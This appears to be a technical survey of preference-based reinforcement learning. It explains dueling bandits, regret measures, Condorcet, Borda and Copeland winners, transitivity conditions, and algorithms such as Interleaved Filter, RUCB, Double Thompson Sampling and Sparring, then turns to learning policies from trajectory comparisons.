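# Preference feedback in sequential decisions, from dueling bandits to multi-step control

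## Actions, trajectories and comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program (the learner) learns how to act from comparisons. A judge reports which of two pieces of behaviour is better, without scoring either, and the learner adjusts its choices to fit many such reports. The judge may be a person, a language model or, in simulations, software with access to a true reward that is hidden from the learner. When each piece of behaviour is a single choice, the problem is called a dueling bandit. Most behaviour worth judging involves many choices. A robot clearing a table makes hundreds of small decisions before anyone can say whether it did well, and the learner then faces the problem of credit assignment, which is to work out from a judgement of the cleared table which decisions were responsible for the result.

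### Bandits and regret

The multi-armed bandit takes its name from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each machine, or arm, pays out a random amount around its own average, which the gambler doesn't know. The gambler can pull the arm that looks best so far to earn money now, or try another to gain information that may be worth more later. The gambler's choices don't change the machines, so the averages stay the same from round to round.

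Regret is the usual measure of how well a learner handles this. If the best arm pays $\mu^*$ on average and the arm chosen in round $t$ pays $\mu_t$ on average, then the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_t).$$

A gambler who alternates between two arms that pay 0.6 and 0.5 earns an average of 0.05 less per round than one who always plays the better arm. This shortfall, called regret, reaches 50 after a thousand rounds. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

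In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and finds out only which one won. A common measure of regret averages how far the two arms fall short of the best one. A learner that has found the best arm therefore stops adding regret only when it plays that arm against itself, and such a duel yields no information. Dueling bandit algorithms differ mainly in how they limit regret before reaching that point.

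### Decisions in sequence

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $x$, such as the positions of a robot's arm and the dishes in front of it. The learner takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on $x$ and $a$ but not on earlier states or actions. An episode lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. Each step also has a reward $r(x,a)$, a number that the learner observes in ordinary reinforcement learning.

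A policy specifies, for each state, either the action to take or the probability of taking each action. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $(x_1, a_1, \ldots, x_H, a_H)$. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return, and a series of consecutive steps within it is a segment.

Two averages do most of the work in the theory. The value $V^\pi(x)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average from state $x$ to the end of the episode. The Q-value $Q^\pi(x,a)$ is the same average when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards:

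$$Q^\pi(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(x')\right],$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows. A robot that spends a step fetching a cloth earns nothing at that step, but the action has a high Q-value because of what it makes possible. Anyone who knew the Q-values of the best policy could act perfectly by taking the action with the highest one in each state.

Ordinary algorithms estimate Q-values from this equation by plugging in the rewards they observe and working backwards from the end of the episode. They can't do this when the rewards are hidden. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give this as the main reason learning from preferences is much harder than learning from rewards.

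### Why anyone would give up the reward

Often there is no reward function to begin with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for either task would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write one. A robot trained on a rough formula tends to satisfy the formula without doing what its designer wanted.

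*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) groups the problems with designing a numerical reward into four kinds. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. A reward that is also meant to guide the learner towards the goal can compete with the goal. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer treatment problem, call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to make up a finite number. When several aims conflict, someone has to decide in advance how much of one to give up for another, usually without knowing the right amount.

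People can instead demonstrate the task, though not for a machine whose body is nothing like a human one. They can also score what they see, but scores need a fixed standard, which people find hard to hold from one clip to the next. In a comparison, each item serves as the standard for the other. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, even for a large pretrained model acting as judge. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found that language-model judges' comparisons were 7 to 10 points more accurate than their separate scores, with a wider gap for the stronger judge. In the same work, however, the judge did little better than chance on pairs of nearly equal failures, which are most of what a learner produces early in training.

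A comparison between two items provides at most one bit of information, however long the items are. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a reward fitted to such limited data can rely on features that correlate with being preferred but don't cause the preference.

### What the judge compares

A judge can compare two actions in the same state, two states, two segments or two whole trajectories. This choice determines how the work is divided between the judge and the learner.

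Comparing actions is the easiest case for the learner, which only has to take the preferred action in each state. But as Wirth and colleagues explain, the preference has to be about long-run results. Judgments about which action looks better right now can't be combined across states, because they provide no way to weigh a small gain in one state against a large loss later. The judge must therefore in effect compare Q-values, which requires knowing how the rest of the episode would go. Sometimes the comparison arises naturally. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) consider a recommendation page that shows a user two items. The user's click is the comparison, and the pair shown also influences what the user wants next.

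Comparing two states means comparing their values. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses a single image for each side of the comparison, so that a vision-language model can supply the preference. To choose an action from a preference between states, the learner also needs to know which actions lead to which states. Short-sighted answers are a problem here too, because it is unclear whether one visit to an excellent state is better than several visits to a good one.

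Segments are the usual compromise in simulated control. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and people took three to five seconds on average to choose between them. Comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing single states, and each answer helped the learner considerably more. However, the clips generally began in different states, so people could prefer a clip because it started from a better position rather than because the learner acted better in it.

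Whole trajectories are the easiest to judge, because the judge sees how things turned out, but they leave all the credit assignment to the learner. Many existing records contain feedback of this kind. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, mention data that show only whether a proof was accepted, whether a patient recovered, or which of two finished attempts a person preferred.

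### From scores to odds

Judges make mistakes and disagree, so the theory needs a rule for how often the better item wins. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each item $A$ has a hidden score $s(A)$, and that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(s(A)-s(B))\right)}.$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess Elo ratings work in much the same way.

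For trajectories, the most common further assumption is that the hidden score is the return, the plain sum of the step rewards. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a majority of methods still follow this formulation closely. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, drop this restriction and let the score depend on features of the whole trajectory that need not be sums over steps. The best policy may then depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

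The formula also underestimates human error on easy pairs, because its error rate falls to zero as the gap in scores widens. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

### One step, then several

When $H = 1$ and every episode starts in the same state, a trajectory is a single action, so comparing two trajectories means comparing two arms, and the problem is exactly a dueling bandit. For larger $H$, we can still view the problem as a bandit by treating every policy as an arm. Pacchiano and colleagues define regret this way. In each round the learner proposes two policies, and its regret for the round is the average of their shortfalls in expected score. But with two actions and 30 states, there are more than a billion deterministic policies, which is too many for a learner to compare one pair at a time.

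Longer episodes also add a new source of randomness. The environment's transitions are random, so the same policy can produce different trajectories from one run to the next, and the judge sees only one trajectory from each policy. The better policy can therefore lose a comparison through bad luck, even when the judge compares the two trajectories correctly.

The learner also cannot construct whichever trajectory would be most informative. In a bandit it can request any pair of arms, but in a decision process it must reach a state before it can try an action there, and the judge also sees what the learner did to get there. Xu and colleagues cite this restriction as a reason why results for bandits that reveal only the sum of several arms' rewards do not carry over directly.

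Comparing two trajectories gives only one bit of feedback for $H$ decisions, and a small example shows the problem this causes. There are three steps with a choice of L or R at each, and only the judge is random. The hidden reward at step 2 is 0.9 for R and 0.2 for L, and at step 3 it is 0.5 for R and 0.1 for L. The reward for R at step 1 is $c$. The judge compares the trajectories RRL and RLR.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
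|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | $c$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | $c + 1.0$ |
| RLR | $c$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | $c + 0.7$ |
| Difference | 0 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The first step cancels, so RRL leads by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 57.4% chance of being preferred, even though its third action is the worse of the two.

The crudest rule credits every action of the winner and debits every action of the loser. When RRL wins, this rule shifts the learner toward the correct action at step 2 and the wrong action at step 3. Repeating the comparison reinforces the error. About 120 repeats are needed for a majority vote to pick out the better trajectory 95% of the time, and by then the learner strongly favors L at step 3. It learns nothing about step 1, because both trajectories start with R.

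A different pair, RRR and RRL, would show which action is better at step 3, because the two trajectories differ only there. RRR wins 59.9% of the time. The learner can request this pair because transitions in this example are deterministic. With random transitions, it may never get two trajectories that differ only in one action, and it has to infer the step rewards from many comparisons that each mix several differences.

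Even unlimited comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores. Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding 5 to every trajectory's score changes no comparison. Xu and colleagues point out that this rules out direct estimates of Q-values, since rewards with different offsets produce the same preferences. The unknown offset is harmless as long as every episode has the same length, because it doesn't change the ranking of trajectories.

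Adding a constant to the reward of every step can change which behaviour is best when episodes can end early. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the exit, a 5-step route returns −5 and a 20-step route returns −20, so the short route is better. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes these returns to +5 and +20, and it becomes best to stay in the maze as long as possible. Yet comparisons between segments of equal length come out the same under both sets of rewards, since each segment gains the same amount. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) identifies this as a flaw in scoring segments by their summed reward, because in tasks of variable length the comparisons cannot distinguish between two reward functions that call for different behaviour.

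## What dueling bandit theory establishes for single choices

When a comparison covers only one decision, the learner doesn't have to work out which decision led to the preference. It only has to find the best option without trying bad ones too often, a problem theorists have nearly solved. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) introduced and named the problem in work on search engines.

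### Interleaved search results

A company that runs a search engine usually has several ranking functions, or rankers, and wants the one whose results users find most useful. It can pay assessors to label documents by relevance, but the labels are expensive and do not reflect who is searching. Clicks cost nothing, but people click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant. Interleaving avoids this problem by merging the lists from two rankers into one page and crediting each click to the ranker that supplied the result. This compares both rankers on the same user and query, and the one with more credit wins the duel.

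The usual alternative is an A/B test, which shows each system to a separate group of users and compares their clicks or purchases. Bi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems*, cite results in which interleaving needed 10 to 100 times less traffic than an A/B test to find the better system. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments with a 60-fold gain in sensitivity. The two methods also tend to agree. Across 75 comparisons that Amazon had run both ways, Bi and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between the effect sizes from the two methods. The methods favored different systems about as often as chance errors would predict.

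### Three kinds of winner

Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, set out the version with a fixed list of $K$ arms. Behind the duels is a preference matrix, a table whose entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability that arm $i$ beats arm $j$. The learner doesn't know the matrix and sees only the results of its duels. The entries stay fixed over time, and $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$ because one of the two arms must win. The arms need not have hidden scores, so the matrix can hold probabilities that no Bradley–Terry model could produce. Here is one with four arms:

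| Chance that row beats column | A | B | C | D | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Arm A beats every other arm more than half the time, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The Borda winner is the arm with the highest average chance of beating the others, which is B by a wide margin. The Copeland winner is the arm that beats the most other arms, regardless of margin. A Condorcet winner is always the Copeland winner too, so A is both here. If D instead beat A 55% of the time, there would be no Condorcet winner. A and B would each beat two arms and tie as Copeland winners, and B would still be the Borda winner. When preferences are cyclic like this, another option is the von Neumann winner, a randomised choice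 that no arm beats more than half the time.

Most of the theory is about finding the Condorcet winner. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue that users who could have either A or B would choose A, so it doesn't matter how the two fare against C and D. The Borda winner also depends on which arms are on the list: without C and D, A has the higher average. Still, it isn't obvious that A is the better choice in the table, since it beats every other arm only narrowly, while B beats C and D by wide margins. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, concede that the Borda winner may be the more appropriate target in a similar but more extreme matrix.

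### Strong and weak regret

Arm 1 is the best arm, and $\Delta_i = p_{1i} - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is its margin over arm $i$. Yue and colleagues define the strong regret of a duel between $i$ and $j$ as $\Delta_i + \Delta_j$ and the weak regret as the smaller of the two margins. Zoghi and colleagues use half the strong regret, which differs only by a constant factor. In the table, a duel between B and C adds 0.10 to the strong regret and 0.05 to the weak regret. A duel between A and C adds 0.05 to the strong regret and nothing to the weak regret.

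Strong regret fits a search engine that shows users a mixture of both rankers' results, because a bad ranker makes the page worse even if the other is good. Weak regret fits a user who can take the better of two options. Unlike strong regret, it lets the learner keep testing other arms against the best arm without adding regret. For Copeland winners, Wu and Liu measure how far each arm falls short of the winner in the fraction of other arms it beats.

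### Transitivity

Yue and colleagues assume that the arms have a true order from best to worst, with each arm beating all the arms below it. They add two conditions on the margins. Write $\Delta_{ij} = p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}$, and take any three arms with $i$ above $j$ and $j$ above $k$. Strong stochastic transitivity requires

$$\Delta_{ik} \ge \max(\Delta_{ij}, \Delta_{jk}),$$

so an arm must do at least as well against a weaker opponent as against a stronger one, and a weak opponent must lose at least as badly to the top arm as to the middle one. The stochastic triangle inequality limits the margin from the other side:

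$$\Delta_{ik} \le \Delta_{ij} + \Delta_{jk}.$$

The table fails the first condition. A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so A should beat C at least 90% of the time, but it does so only 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both conditions. In that model, the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Odds of 11 to 9 and 9 to 1 therefore give 11 to 1, or about 92%, which lies between the 90% that transitivity requires and the 95% that the triangle inequality allows. The arm with the highest Bradley–Terry score is also the Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winner.

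Interleaved Filter, the algorithm of Yue and colleagues, shows where the conditions matter. It picks a champion at random and duels it against each remaining arm in turn. When there is enough evidence that the champion beats an arm, the algorithm drops that arm. When there is enough evidence that an arm beats the champion, that arm becomes the new champion, and the algorithm also drops every arm that was trailing the old champion, even if the evidence against them was weak. Once one arm remains, the algorithm plays it against itself until round $T$.

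The error in an estimated win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of duels, so it takes on the order of $\log T / \Delta^2$ duels to settle a contest with margin $\Delta$. If each of those duels costs about $\Delta$ in regret, the contest costs about $\log T / \Delta$. Interleaved Filter needs on the order of $K$ contests, which gives an expected regret of

$$O\left(\frac{K}{\Delta}\log T\right),$$

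where $\Delta$ is now the best arm's margin over the runner-up.

Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that this margin is the smallest one the best arm has over any other arm. It also justifies the early discards. An arm better than the new champion would have beaten the old champion at least as often as the new one did, so it is unlikely to have been trailing. Without the discards, the bound has an extra factor of $\log K$. The triangle inequality is needed only for strong regret, because a decent champion could otherwise spend a long time duelling terrible arms, and each of those duels adds a lot of regret. Under the triangle inequality, an opponent can be much worse than the best arm only if it is much worse than the champion or the champion is far from the best. In the first case the champion wins quickly, and in the second the learner soon finds a better champion.

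### Why no algorithm can do much better

Yue and colleagues also proved that any algorithm must have regret of order $(K/\Delta)\log T$ on some problems. Consider a problem in which arm 1 is best and the better arm in any pair is favored by the same margin $\Delta$, and a second problem that differs only in that arm $j$ is ranked first. Duels without $j$ have the same odds in both problems, so only duels with $j$ help the learner tell the problems apart, and each provides information of order $\Delta^2$ at most. A learner with low regret in both problems needs information of order $\log T$, so it must play arm $j$ about $\log T/\Delta^2$ times even when arm 1 is best, and each play adds at least $\Delta$ to its regret. The same is true of all $K-1$ arms other than arm 1.

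When $\Delta$ is small, the bound is large, but each bad choice adds little regret. If every other arm trails the best by $\Delta$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2\Delta T$. The worst case occurs when the two bounds are equal, at $\Delta$ of around $\sqrt{K \log T / T}$, where the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$.

Keeping regret low is a different problem from finding the best arm in the fewest comparisons. Computer scientists already had tournament methods for finding the best arm, but a tournament can use an enormous number of duels to decide which of two nearly identical bad arms is better, and each of those duels adds a lot of regret. Interleaved Filter avoids this by dropping both arms as soon as a good champion has beaten them, without ranking them against each other.

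### How real preferences compare with the assumptions

Zoghi and colleagues checked the assumptions on 64 simple rankers, each sorting documents by a single feature such as PageRank. They simulated users' clicks from relevance labels and ran 4,000 interleaved comparisons for each pair. As they drew larger random subsets of the rankers, the chance of a complete order from best to worst fell rapidly, because some rankers beat each other in cycles. At every subset size, more than 97% of subsets had a Condorcet winner. With 4,000 comparisons, a win rate is uncertain by about 0.8 percentage points, so some of the cycles among closely matched rankers may be noise.

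Bi and colleagues tested 10 rankers on live users at Amazon, interleaving all 45 pairs, and found no cycle. However, their test would have missed a cycle among closely matched rankers, because five of the ten were statistically indistinguishable.

The 2011 algorithm Beat the Mean tolerates violations of strong transitivity up to a factor $\gamma$, but its regret bound contains $\gamma^7$. On the full set of 64 rankers, Zoghi and colleagues found $\gamma = 47.3$, which multiplies the bound by about 500 billion. A bound that large is useless in practice, which is a good reason to want algorithms that assume only a Condorcet winner.

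### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), which Zoghi and colleagues introduced, is such an algorithm. It extends a standard bandit method that judges each arm by an optimistic estimate, meaning the arm's average so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. RUCB does this for pairs. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$ by round $t$, the optimistic estimate of $i$'s chance against $j$ is

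$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An arm's estimate against itself is exactly ½, and a pair that has never met gets a value well above ½. Each round then has three steps:

1. Find all arms whose optimistic estimate is at least ½ against every other arm. These are the arms that could still be the Condorcet winner. Pick one of them at random as champion $c$, or any arm at random if there are none.
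2. As the opponent, pick the arm $d$ with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion, $u_{dc}$.
3. Duel $c$ against $d$ and record the result.

Suppose that, with $\alpha = 0.51$, B has won 45 of its 100 duels against A by round 1,000. The bonus is 0.19, so B's estimate against A is 0.64 and B may still become champion. By round 10,000 the two have dueled 2,000 times and B has still won 45%. The bonus has fallen to 0.048, so B's estimate is 0.498, which is below 0.5 and rules B out as champion. B can become eligible again later, because the bonus grows slowly with $t$ while the two aren't dueling.

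The optimism in step 1 helps an arm become champion, and the optimism in step 2 helps its rivals. A champion plays itself only when no rival has an optimistic estimate above ½ against it. This prevents the algorithm from settling early into duels between an arm and itself, which provide no information.

The 2013 analysis bounds the regret by a sum over all pairs of arms, plus a constant. If every other arm trails the best by $\Delta$, each pair contributes up to $(4\alpha/\Delta)\ln t$. With 64 arms there are 2,016 pairs but only 63 arms other than the best, so this bound is about 32 times larger than one that counts each of those arms once. The 2014 version by Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues tightened the bound to order $K \log t$, which matches the growth of the lower bound. The hard problems behind that lower bound satisfy both of Yue's conditions on the margins, so assuming those conditions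 doesn't improve the order of growth with $K$ and $t$. Unlike Interleaved Filter, RUCB doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance.

In simulated duels between 16, 32 and 64 of the rankers, RUCB ended with one-tenth to one-fifth the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, an algorithm that duels random pairs and removes clear losers. The tests used $\alpha = 0.51$. The high-probability bound covers this value, but the 2013 bound on average regret requires $\alpha > 1$.

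### Double Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, replaces the bonus with a random draw. The learner keeps a probability distribution over how good each arm might be, draws one possible value for each arm, and plays the arm with the highest value. Arms the learner has rarely tried have wide distributions, so their values are sometimes the highest and the learner plays them.

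For dueling bandits, Wu and Liu keep a distribution for each pair of arms over the chance that arm $i$ beats arm $j$. After $w_{ij}$ wins and $w_{ji}$ losses, this is a Beta distribution with parameters $w_{ij}+1$ and $w_{ji}+1$, which is flat before the first duel and narrows around the observed win rate. To choose the first arm, their algorithm draws a value for every pair and picks the arm that beats the most others in those draws. To choose the second, it makes fresh draws for each arm's chance against the first arm and picks the highest. The first arm has a fixed value of ½ in this second choice, so it duels itself if no other arm's draw exceeds ½.

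With random draws alone, the algorithm can keep choosing the wrong first arm for a very long time. Wu and Liu describe a matrix in which arm 1 beats every other arm 50.1% of the time, while arm 2 loses narrowly to arm 1 and always beats the rest. Arm 1's draws are close to coin flips, so with ten arms it appears to beat four or five others, while arm 2 appears to beat at least eight and would be chosen instead. To prevent this, the algorithm uses RUCB's optimistic estimates to count how many arms each arm could possibly beat, and it chooses the first arm from those with the highest count. Once arm 2 has lost to arm 1 often enough, its count drops to eight while arm 1's remains at nine. A similar rule excludes from the second choice any arm that almost certainly beats the first, since that duel would provide little information.

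This algorithm works even without a Condorcet winner. Wu and Liu proved regret of order $K^2\log T$ for Copeland winners in general, provided no two arms are exactly tied. They improved this to $K\log T + K^2 \log\log T$ for Condorcet winners, and for Copeland winners under one further condition that they expect to hold in most practical cases. The second term hardly grows with time (after a million rounds $\log\log T$ is about 2.6), but it can dominate when there are many arms. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), the basic algorithm breaks ties at random and so keeps exploring every potential winner, which makes its regret grow with the number of winners. Wu and Liu's second version breaks ties by estimated regret instead.

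### Sharper bounds and harder targets

A bound that uses only the smallest margin is loose when most arms are easy to rule out. If the arms have hidden scores, the algorithm in *Factored Bandits* (2018) has regret that depends on each arm's own gap, of order $\sum_a \log T/\Delta(a)$ plus a term proportional to $K$. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) also establishes the optimal constant factor. Its lower bound uses the information divergence, which measures how quickly repeated samples distinguish two probabilities, and it gives the first algorithm whose regret matches that bound as $T$ grows. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) extends the lower bound to Copeland winners, where the minimum regret still grows as $\log T$.

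As Zoghi and colleagues point out, an ordinary bandit algorithm can find the Borda winner by treating "duel this arm against a random opponent" as a pull. But if regret counts both arms in every duel, the random opponents add to it, and many of them are bad. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves that the worst-case regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ when the win probabilities depend on known features of the arms, and gives an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring other factors, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the $\sqrt{T}$ of the Condorcet case.

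### From duels to ordinary bandits

Much of this work adapted ordinary bandit methods to duels one at a time. Reusing the methods directly would be simpler, but they need a reward for each pull. Treating each pair of arms as a single arm that gives a reward of 1 when the first of the pair wins doesn't work, because the algorithm ends up choosing the most lopsided duel. In the table, that is B against C or D, so A would rarely be chosen. When the preferences come from hidden values, the algorithm ends up pairing the best option with the worst. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) shows in a lemma that the regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

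Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, found three reductions that avoid this trap. The simplest, Sparring, runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each copy chooses one of the two arms, and the copy whose arm wins gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. Suppose the left copy plays $i$ and the right copy plays $j$. If the left copy had played the best arm instead, it would have earned $p_{1j} - p_{ij}$ more on average, and the right copy would have earned $p_{1i} - p_{ji}$ more. Because $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$, these shortfalls add up to

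$$(p_{1j} - p_{ij}) + (p_{1i} - p_{ji}) = p_{1i} + p_{1j} - 1 = \Delta_i + \Delta_j,$$

which is the strong regret of the duel. So two algorithms that each have low regret as ordinary bandits must together have low regret as a dueling bandit. The identity doesn't even require transitivity.

However, each copy's rewards depend on the other copy's choices, which change as it learns. Most bandit guarantees assume that an arm's average reward stays fixed. Ailon and colleagues proved regret bounds for their other two reductions, Doubler and MultiSBM, but only conjectured one for Sparring, which outperformed both in experiments. Their reductions also assumed hidden scores. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) later showed that the two-copy reduction works for general preference matrices if the copies run an algorithm that handles changing rewards. The resulting bounds for Condorcet winners match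 or improve on the best earlier ones.

A learner that can get both rewards and duels should probably use only one of them to rule out each inferior arm, whichever adds less regret for that arm. The lower bound in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) suggests this approach.

### A short list of arms, playable at will

For a fixed list of unrelated arms, each of these bounds grows at least linearly with $K$. This is manageable with ten rankers, but when every policy counts as an arm, a regret bound of order $K \log T$ can easily exceed the number of rounds anyone could run.

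Dueling bandit algorithms can handle very large sets of arms by assuming that similar arms perform similarly. Yue and Joachims let the arms be all the points in a $d$-dimensional ball, for instance the weights that a ranker puts on each feature of a document, and assumed a smooth hidden score with a single peak. Their algorithm keeps a current point and duels it against a nearby point in a random direction. If the nearby point wins, the current point moves a small step in that direction, and otherwise it stays. The regret grows as $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, which does not depend on the number of arms, but $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000 after a million rounds. They used the algorithm to tune a ranker with 367 features in simulated web searches. Contextual dueling bandits, where the best arm depends on the situation, need similar assumptions.

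The algorithms also need to be able to run any duel as often as they choose. In the RUCB example above, A and B had to meet about 2,000 times under the same conditions before B dropped out. Even search engines can't always arrange this. Bi and colleagues interleaved all their pairs at once instead of running a dueling bandit, partly because they wanted a full ranking of the systems and partly because shifting live traffic between rounds is hard to engineer. They also noted that users in a later round may still be influenced by what they saw in an earlier one. The rounds are then no longer separate choices, because what the learner shows in one round affects the conditions of the next comparison.

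## Comparing policies, or actions in each state

A dueling bandit can handle a task with many steps if each arm is a whole policy. Alternatively, the learner can run a separate bandit in each state, with the actions available there as the arms.

Treating each policy as an arm avoids credit assignment, because a duel compares whole policies. But there are $A^S$ deterministic policies with $A$ actions in each of $S$ states, so ten states with two actions each give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ arms. An algorithm that assumes the arms are unrelated has to try all of them, because a duel between two policies gives it no information about a third, even if the third differs from one of them in only one state.

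Policies that differ in a single state are also hard to tell apart. Suppose 10% of episodes reach that state, and winning margins are proportional to differences in value. If the better action wins 60% of comparisons that start in that state, the better policy wins only 51% of comparisons that start at the beginning of the episode. The margin over 50% is a tenth as large, so the learner needs about 100 times as many comparisons to detect it.

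### Searching over policy parameters

Early experiments made the search manageable by describing each policy with a short list of numbers. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), used between 12 and 100 numbers, which set how features of the state affect the chance of each action. They assume that the judge has a target policy in mind. The learner shows the judge two short segments that start in the same state, and the judge tends to prefer the one closer to what the target policy would have done from there. If the target policy has parameters $\theta$, segment $i$ beats segment $j$ with probability

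$$\Phi\left(\frac{d_j(\theta) - d_i(\theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $d_i(\theta)$ is the average distance between segment $i$ and the segments that the target policy would produce, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance adds up the differences in state and action at each step.

The learner keeps a probability distribution over $\theta$. Each answer from the judge is more likely under some values of $\theta$ than others, so one comparison changes the weight of every policy. The hidden score measures resemblance to a target instead of reward. This makes credit assignment easier, but the judge must know what good behaviour looks like from each starting state.

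Wilson and colleagues also tested how much it helps to choose the comparisons carefully. Their most selective method generates many candidate pairs of segments and picks the pair whose answer should change the distribution most. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the learner needed more than 500 random comparisons to do as well as it did with 50 chosen ones. Random pairs of policies often behaved almost identically there, so the judge's answers carried little information. Choosing helped much less in two other tasks. In Acrobot, a two-link robot that swings up into a handstand, 25 random comparisons were enough.

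In all four tasks, the judge was a program that applied the same distance formula and the same kind of noise that the learner assumed. The results would therefore probably be worse with human judges.

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), used an evolution strategy, a search method that generates a batch of candidate policies, keeps the best few and generates the next batch near them. It needs only a ranking of the candidates, so comparisons can replace rewards. To get the ranking, the algorithm runs each candidate several times and compares every trajectory from one candidate with every trajectory from another. It stops comparing two candidates once it is clear which is better, or once it has determined whether each belongs among the best few. Policies can beat each other in cycles, so the algorithm ranks each candidate by how many others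 it beats.

The ranking procedure uses few trajectories but many comparisons. On artificial data with ten options, it needed fewer samples than a standard procedure that uses numerical scores, usually with equal or better accuracy. But $n$ trajectories from each of two candidates make $n^2$ comparisons, and since these come from only $2n$ independent runs, the uncertainty still shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used batches of seven candidates and allowed up to 100 trajectories each, so one batch could require 210,000 comparisons, which a program can handle but a person can't. The researchers suggest training a model to make some of the comparisons in the judge's place.

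The main test was a simulated cancer treatment in which a policy sets the drug dose each month for six months. Higher doses shrink the tumor but are more toxic. A program compared patients in pairs and ranked any patient who survived above any who died. If both survived, it ranked one higher only if that patient had both a smaller final tumor and a lower peak of toxicity, and it left the pair unranked if each was better on one measure. It also left the pair unranked if both died, so if 80% of patients die, at least 64% of pairs provide no information about which policy is better.

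When Busa-Fekete and colleagues changed the simulation so that more patients survived, the methods that learned from comparisons had the highest survival rates. Yet their total reward, under the numerical reward function from earlier work, was no better than that of random or constant doses. The researchers conclude that the reward function did not express the real aim. This is a good argument for using comparisons to specify a goal, but it isn't evidence that learning from comparisons takes less data, because the methods trained on comparisons and those trained on numerical rewards were optimizing different goals.

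### Comparing actions by rollout

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, rank the actions within each state. Their method relies on rollouts, which are runs of a policy from a chosen state to the end of the episode. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2013, describe it as a loop:

1. Pick some states, and pairs of actions to compare in each.
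2. From state $x$, take action $a$ and then follow the current policy $\pi$ to the end. Go back to $x$, take action $a'$, and follow $\pi$ again.
3. Ask the judge which trajectory is better, and record its first action as the preferred one in $x$.
4. Train a model on these records to rank the actions in any state. The new policy takes the top-ranked action, and the loop starts again.

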